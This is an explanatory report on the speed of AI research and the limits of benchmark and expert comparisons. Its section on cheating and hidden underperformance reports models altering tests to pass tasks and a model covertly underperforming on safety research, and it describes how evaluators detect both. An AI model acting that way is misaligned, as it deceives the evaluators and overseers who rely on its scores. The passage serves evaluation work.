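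METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides stronger evidence of recent acceleration. METR's staff spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures, which are based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

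METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Four-fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so progress would be about 1.7 times as fast as before because of AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.)

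Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a modest acceleration of overall progress implies a much larger acceleration of researchers' work. Progress comes from more computing power for training and from better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If algorithms contribute two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast.

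Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, and only labour increases, output grows with the square root of labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, which requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner at this pace, so she raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's method could have supported a wide range of answers, and people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

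There are good reasons not to put a halved doubling time straight into the formula. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the claim about AI's share. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis choices. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate is 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that METR takes no payment for such work, but it depends on companies for access.

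Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubled pace rules out the view that a shortage of computing power was already limiting all progress. Such a shortage could still become the limit later, especially if new algorithms help only in larger training runs.

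*TasteVal* shows how much a single trend can move a forecast. Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time for experimental judgement into the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and raised the probability that better judgement alone would cause runaway progress from 51% to 88%. Jaffe and Sherburn call the substitution naive, and it assumes that a trend measured over less than a year on eight tasks will continue. The final score shows no acceleration, so a forecaster who relied on it would have had little reason to change the date.

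### The case for slower progress

Exponential growth in the horizon can't continue forever, and Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that it was already ending. They fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to METR's horizons and concluded that the point of fastest growth had passed. (This curve describes growth over time, unlike the one that relates success to task length.)

Later measurements are strong evidence against that fit. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so after that point it can never double again. Even if the starting point is Opus 4.6's 12 hours, the ceiling would be below 24 hours, and by November the best models had reached about 40 hours.

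But a later flattening would be hard to predict. If the 50% horizon had a ceiling of 400 hours, its growth at 40 hours would be only 10% slower than with no ceiling, a difference far too small to detect in METR's data. Models would still reach a horizon of 167 hours in about 10 months instead of 7. With a ceiling of 200 hours they would need about 16 months, and with a ceiling of 150 hours they would never reach it. METR avoids logistic fits because tiny changes in early data can produce wildly different ceilings. It has seen no slowdown so far.

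Reinforcement learning may be a more specific limit. Companies use it to train reasoning models by rewarding successful attempts, and it began as a small part of their computing budgets. Suppose its computing starts at 1% of the total and grows tenfold a year while the total grows threefold. Its share rises to 3%, 11% and 37% over three years, then reaches 100% during the fourth. After that, its computing can grow only as fast as the total, threefold a year. If the horizon grew in proportion to this computing, its doubling time would go from 3.6 months to 7.6, roughly the old rate.

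The real shares are mostly secret, so nobody outside the companies can tell when this slowdown begins. There is no sign of it in the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, though some observers expected it to begin in 2026. More efficient training could also make up for some of the missing computing power.

The more immediate objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). For the particular models the companies used, the gaps are smaller, at 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

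If 12 minutes is the right starting point, models need 9.7 more doublings to complete 80% of month-long tasks. That would take almost three years at the faster rate and more than five and a half at the slower one. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts, so even the slower rate could be too fast for this kind of work.

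Part of the gap may come from tasks that nobody could complete, an objection that Naam also discusses. If 15% of real requests are impossible or too vague, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.6, this makes the 80% horizon five times shorter. If 20% are impossible or too vague, the horizon falls to zero however good the model is. A fair comparison would give the same requests to people, whose success rate would also be below 100%.

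OpenAI's figures look better for agents at a lower reliability threshold. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, still far short of a working week. Results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

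The benchmark horizon and the internal one apply to different kinds of work. METR's doubling time suits self-contained programming tasks with automatic tests. The internal figures are a better starting point for ordinary requests from researchers, but a few months of data are too little to establish their growth rate.

### Current forecasts

The detailed forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would prefer an all-AI research staff to the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the group's forecasters think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

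Estimates of this date vary by method. Extrapolating the recent rise in research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027, and doing the same with staff members' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. The full simulation, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of AI's contribution, gives a median of February 2027.

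These dates are less independent than they look. Several of the methods use data from Anthropic, and the biggest influence on the group was the METR assessment, whose key evidence is secret. The forecasts have also changed quickly. In August 2026, the member with the shortest timeline gave SAR an even chance of arriving before 2029. Under the model behind that forecast, the acceleration that METR reported in November had less than a 4% chance of happening.

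Lifland and colleagues also forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Their probabilities that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. This level of AI requires much more than SAR does, but they expect only a short gap between the two because automated researchers would speed up further progress.

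OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had achieved an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. The definition of an intern includes no success rate, so OpenAI could announce the achievement even though data it published two months later showed agents failing at more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks.

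The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was more cautious until recently. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November 2026, he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his forecast mainly because AI had progressed so quickly in mathematics. That progress is good evidence about research with checkable results, but weaker evidence about fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

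In a debate Patel published two weeks later, Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, gave a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil has long argued that AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on ideas, so replacing the researchers speeds it up less than one might expect. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance of a similar event happening a year earlier. The two sides do disagree, but by less than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest, because those dates refer to different events.

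The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab instead places people on the scale used to rank models. It adds human test scores to a database closely related to Epoch's capability index, treating each group of people as another model. On technical and scientific tests, experts in a field score 2.54, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 scores 2.81, committees of experts score 2.97 and top performers score 4.53. A straight line through the best models' scores reaches the top performers' score in October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

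That interval is too narrow. Most human groups have only two to four scores, and the published list of technical tests gives two for top performers. One comes from the best player in a test of recognising places from photographs, and the other from a three-time Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist on competition problems. Scores from different people would have moved the line. The database also ended with GPT-5, so the projection doesn't include models from the past year.

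### From narrow tasks to whole jobs

The forecasts concern events of very different breadth, so a wide spread of dates is to be expected.

| Event | Breadth | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Models complete 80% of month-long software tasks | Bounded tasks | March 2028 to June 2029, by the formula |
| Models match top performers on technical tests | Bounded tasks | October 2027 (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab) |
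| Companies prefer AI researchers to the best people without AI | One occupation | 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) |
| AI matches the best experts in every field | Nearly all expert work | By 2030 (Patel) |
| Full automation | All work | Median of 2040 (Erdil) |

The order of the first three rows looks wrong, since an AI that could replace a research department should also be able to finish month-long software tasks. One possible explanation is that Lifland and colleagues expect progress to accelerate, while the formula leaves acceleration out. Another, which Cotra suggests, is that a team of AI researchers could split its projects into shorter tasks. Anyone who accepts both the formula's dates and a SAR in 2027 is relying on one of these explanations.

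The formula can also give a rough estimate of how much later an agent could do a whole job than a narrow task. A job includes many kinds of work, and an agent can take over all of it only when it can do the kind it is worst at. If its horizon for that work is *k* times shorter than for programming and grows at the same rate, the delay is D × log₂ k. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the economy. A factor of 1,000 means about ten more doublings, which take three years at the faster rate and almost six at the slower one. If agents could do month-long programming tasks in early 2028, they would then be able to do month-long tasks in their weakest kind of work in the early 2030s.

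The assumption of equal growth is doubtful, since skills that are harder to check than programming may improve more slowly. If the horizon for the weakest part of a job doubled only once a year, the same 1,000-fold gap would take ten years to close, and AI models could not do the whole job until the late 2030s, even if they improved much faster at programming. Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Erdil could come from different views of these slower skills.

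Employers and customers may also take time to use what models can do. A reader of the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's post objected that models could hardly have passed "domain experts" in 2025 when companies still employed those experts. The Lab replied that its claim covered only scores on closed tests. Malo and colleagues find a similar delay in the software market. Agents have become much better at building programs, and 32% of respondents to a survey of organisations said they had decided against at least one software purchase because they could build the functions themselves. Yet purchased software's share of US investment has risen.

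## Why comparisons become less informative as models improve

Every estimate of how long experts will stay ahead depends on test results. These become harder to interpret as models improve, because there are fewer tasks that models fail and fewer experts who still work without AI.

### Running out of hard tasks

When experts and models both succeed at nearly everything, it takes far more tasks to tell them apart. The number of tasks each side must attempt for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% threshold, is roughly

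n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. If an expert fails 40% of the tasks and a model fails 20%, n is about 80. With failure rates of 2% and 1%, the model still fails half as often as the expert, but n is about 2,300.

A test is *saturated* when models score too high on it to be told apart. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results.

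METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so saturation makes it imprecise instead. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20. (The published figure is 12 hours, perhaps because METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March.)

Longer tasks would help, but someone has to pay people to do them. Suppose METR added 30 tasks of 80 hours each and had three experts attempt every one. That is 30 × 80 × 3 = 7,200 hours of work, or more than three and a half years for one person. At $50 an hour, which Lee gives as METR's minimum, it would cost $360,000. Other reasonable assumptions make it more expensive:

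| Assumption | Cost of timing 30 tasks |
|---|---|
| Three attempts per task at $50 an hour | $360,000 |
| Six attempts per task, because half of them fail | $720,000 |
| Three attempts per task at RE-Bench's rate of about $232 an hour | $1.67 million |

Even three successful attempts give only a rough estimate of how long a task takes experts. If experts differ from one another by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the average of three is typically off by a factor of about 1.6, so a task recorded as 80 hours might really take 50 or 130. These errors partly cancel out over 30 tasks, unless the experts as a group are unusually fast or slow.

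Recruitment could be harder than funding. An 80-hour task takes two weeks of full-time work, or eight weeks at ten hours a week. Lee expects METR would struggle to find experienced programmers for work lasting several weeks, since many would have to quit their jobs.

The new tasks would not stay hard for long either. On METR's curve with β at 0.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at about 35% of 80-hour tasks. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the success rate on those tasks will reach 90% in about 17 months, and recruiting the experts and timing their work could take much of that period.

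Organisers can save money by asking experts to estimate the times for all 30 tasks, then timing people on ten chosen at random. If those ten take 1.5 times as long as estimated, the other 20 estimates probably need multiplying by 1.5 as well. This costs $120,000 in wages plus the estimators' fees, instead of $360,000 in wages.

A better way to find out who is ahead is to use a task with no maximum score, such as making a program run faster. The score then shows how far ahead a model is even after it beats the best expert. Anthropic's hiring test works this way, and it could still distinguish Claude models from one another after most candidates had fallen behind. But few kinds of work can be scored like this, which limits what can be compared.

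### Experts who still work without AI

OpenAI's researchers are an extreme example of how quickly unaided work can disappear. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model time a day at list prices. The figure reached $2,400 in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

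Experts elsewhere pay for their tokens and probably use fewer of them. But as the use of AI agents spreads, the experts who agree to work without AI for two weeks will be less and less typical of their profession. Some will never have adopted agents, and others will be out of practice at working without them.

The work that people are willing to do without AI also becomes unrepresentative. METR had this problem when it studied how much AI speeds up software developers, who had to do some of their work without it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, some developers left work out of the study because they expected AI to speed it up. Many also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to measure.

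Suppose a developer's tasks each take six hours alone, but with AI half take two hours and half take five. AI then makes the developer about 1.7 times as fast (12/7). If the developer withholds the two-hour tasks from a study, the measured speed-up is only 1.2 (6/5). Comparisons between experts and models have the same problem, because the withheld tasks are those on which a model is most likely to be ahead.

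One solution is to let everyone use AI and compare people who have different models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

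This was one task, and METR presents the result as an unpolished research note. The design is promising, though, because it doesn't require anyone to give up AI. The human baseline could become a person using last year's model, and each year's comparison could build on the one before. If three yearly comparisons each showed a 1.8-fold gain, people with the newest model would be about 5.8 times as fast as people with the oldest. Errors would also compound, so overestimating each step by 20% would make the total 73% too high.

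Comparing two groups of people doesn't show whether the people contribute anything, so the organisers also need to test the new model alone. If it does as well alone as it does with an expert, the expert adds nothing to the result on that task. If the new model alone only does as well as an expert using last year's model, an expert's help improves the result about as much as a year of progress in AI.

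### Memorised answers and secret tasks

*Contamination* is the presence of a test's problems or answers in a model's training data. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the answers and can solve a share *p* of the other tasks, its score is

c + (1 − c) × p.

A model that can solve half of all new tasks scores 60% if it has memorised a fifth of the answers. It therefore beats an expert who scores 55%, although the expert is better at new tasks. This contamination can also make progress look faster than it is, as may have happened with Anthropic's historical bugs.

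Evaluators can prevent much of this by keeping tasks secret, as METR does with some of its own. Testing a model still requires giving it the tasks, so for open models METR must find a hosting company that can run them without keeping the data.

Secrecy also stops outsiders from looking for faulty questions, as they can with MMLU. But once a published task's answer is in the training data of new models, the money spent on expert attempts is largely wasted. At $50 an hour, three attempts at an 80-hour task cost $12,000. A compromise is to publish a random half of the tasks and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can check the published half for errors, and if later models do much better on it than on the secret half, contamination is the likely reason.

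This check would be weak with 30 tasks. If a model solves about half of them, its success rates on two sets of 15 would have to differ by about 36 percentage points to stand out from chance. For smaller tests, it may be better to keep everything secret and let an independent expert inspect the tasks.

### Cheating and hidden underperformance

A model can raise its score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work, for example by changing the tests meant to check its program. Leading models differ widely in how often they cheat on tasks, according to the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan made public in December 2026. Two models with the same raw score may therefore differ a good deal in how much of the work they did.

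Even occasional cheating inflates a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model honestly completes 40% of tasks of a certain length. If it also cheats successfully on one in ten of the tasks it would otherwise fail, it scores 46%. With β at 0.6, its horizon then appears about a third longer than it is. If it cheats successfully on half of those tasks, it scores 70%, and its horizon appears to be more than four times its true length.

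METR uses language models, keyword searches and its own staff to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and correct the scores. The roughly 1,000 runs in an evaluation would take about a day if nothing went wrong, but the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR has limited capacity and skips some models. At one point, its list of recent models without a published time horizon included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

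A run in which the model cheats by exploiting a loophole should count as a failure for someone who wants to use the model, because the work isn't done. To find out what the model is capable of, evaluators should repeat the run with the loophole closed, since the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. Experts' runs need the same checks, because people find loopholes too.

A score can also be too low because the model performed below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reported that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. A comparison with experts on those tasks might have shown a lead that the experts did not have.

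Evaluators can try to detect deliberate underperformance by giving a model equally difficult tasks with different stated purposes. If the model does much better under one stated purpose than another, the lower score doesn't measure its ability. But if it holds back whatever the purpose, its results look like ordinary failures. AI companies have begun to look for both cheating and deliberate underperformance, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes assessments of each.

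### Horizons on benchmarks and at work

Even an accurate score on bounded tasks may be a poor guide to ordinary work. The best evidence comes from the research staff of AI companies, who give agents real tasks all day. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeeded, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. EconoTimes reports how often the agents succeeded without human help in March and October 2026. The two right-hand columns below come from drawing METR's logistic curve through each pair of rates, treating the groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

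| Month | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes are close to Naam's figure of about 12 minutes for OpenAI. Naam's benchmark projections are 33 times the internal horizon for OpenAI and 41 times for Google, which implies a projected horizon of between six and seven hours in both cases.

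The 80% horizons are unreliable because they lie far outside the range of task lengths in the two groups. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

The choice of success rate also affects how fast the agents seem to be improving. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months between March and October, not much slower than on METR's benchmark. The 80% horizon grew at a pace that would take about 19 months to double it. Naam's argument that progress is far slower at work than on benchmarks therefore applies to tasks an agent must complete reliably, but it is much weaker for tasks where the user can discard a failed attempt and try again.

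The 33-fold gap also depends on whose working time the two measures use. METR times people who are new to a task, and on METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who already know the code, 12 minutes of their time corresponds to 1 to 3.6 hours for an outsider, and the gap would be about two- to sevenfold. If the estimates are for outsiders, the gap remains 33-fold.

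Some of the gap may also matter less than its size suggests. Nguyen and Fithian found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for models than two-minute tasks. Going from 12 minutes to 6.6 hours takes about five doublings, and more than one of them falls below 30 minutes, where models may need little extra ability. This assumes that OpenAI's internal tasks follow the same pattern as METR's.

The two measures also treat help differently. A benchmark task comes with complete instructions, while a researcher's request may leave something out and need a correction halfway through. OpenAI found that, over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October figures count only successes without help, although a new employee who asked one question before finishing the same job would not normally be considered to have failed.

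Researchers may also have changed what they delegate, as EconoTimes notes. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 80% on easy requests and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. If researchers then raise the share of hard requests from 20% to 80%, the overall success rate falls from 52% to 48%, even though the agents improved on both.

For all these reasons, the ratios of 33 and 41 don't measure how much benchmarks exaggerate ability. But these reasons don't fully explain the ratios. Fewer than half of two-to-four-hour tasks succeeded without help, even at a company whose staff know its agents well. Google's October report also finds no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and says people remain involved even where agents have automated parts of it. Naam points out that Anthropic has published no data of comparable detail, so its agents could be doing better or worse.

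A fairer test would give the same random sample of researchers' real requests to an agent and to a capable employee who doesn't know the project. The organisers would time the employee, allow both sides to ask the same number of questions and have another researcher judge the results without knowing whose they were. The number of requests that neither side completed would show how many were impossible or too vague. Such a test is slow and expensive, and outsiders could check the result only if the company let them see at least some of its research.

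### GDPval and one researcher's job

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with industry experts on realistic tasks from many occupations, and it took hundreds of experts to build. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), GPT-5.2 had matched the experts by February 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. Yet AI's effects on the economy remained small. Much stronger models have come out since, so GDPval is now more useful for comparing models with one another than for estimating when the experts' lead will end.

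Epoch AI's explanation is that benchmarks need tasks that are easy to run and score, which rules out much of what people do. One of its researchers therefore spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get agents to do each of three tasks from Epoch AI's own work:

| Task | Result in early 2026 | Researcher's forecast of an even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | Late 2027 |
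| Write an article from supplied data | Worse than starting again, despite about 40 comments from the researcher | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

The agents did worst on probably the simplest task, moving an article, which takes the researcher about two hours of tedious work. Claude, running in a web browser, could not reliably copy and paste the text. Epoch AI cites a METR finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen. If horizons for such tasks keep doubling about twice a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, they would reach the present horizon for programming in about three years.

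This test is small and subjective, because the researcher chose the tasks, judged the results and had a personal interest in the answer. The models tested are also more than a year old. When forecasting the website task, the researcher expected models to have a time horizon of about one day by the end of 2026, but METR reported about a working week in November. The task would take a person who knows the economic model several days, so on METR's curve a current model should have at least an even chance of completing it. Running the same three tasks again would show whether that prediction holds for real work, and people in other jobs could do the same with little effort.

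The strongest defence of the benchmarks is that these failures reflect missing tools and information more than a lack of ability. The agent that struggled to copy text might have managed with direct access to the document. The agent that wrote the article knew little about the researcher's preferences, which a human colleague would have learned over months. The researcher also spent less than an hour on each task, and Epoch AI acknowledges that heavier users may get much more out of the same models. The rapid growth in use at OpenAI suggests that companies need time to connect agents to their systems and learn what to delegate.

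Researchers can test this defence by giving the agent the files, permissions and past correspondence that an employee has. If the agent then succeeds, the experts' lead came from this access and could end quickly. If it still fails, it lacks an ability that the benchmark did not measure. Kinniment and colleagues tried to measure more of these abilities with the open-ended tasks they used in November. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the change but said much more work was needed, according to Newsroom America.

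OpenAI expects that as agents take over more research tasks, researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. If agents did 80% of a job instantly and only a person could do the rest, that person could get through at most five times as much work. A benchmark made up of the automated 80% would show the model far ahead, even though the employer would still need someone who could do the remaining 20%.
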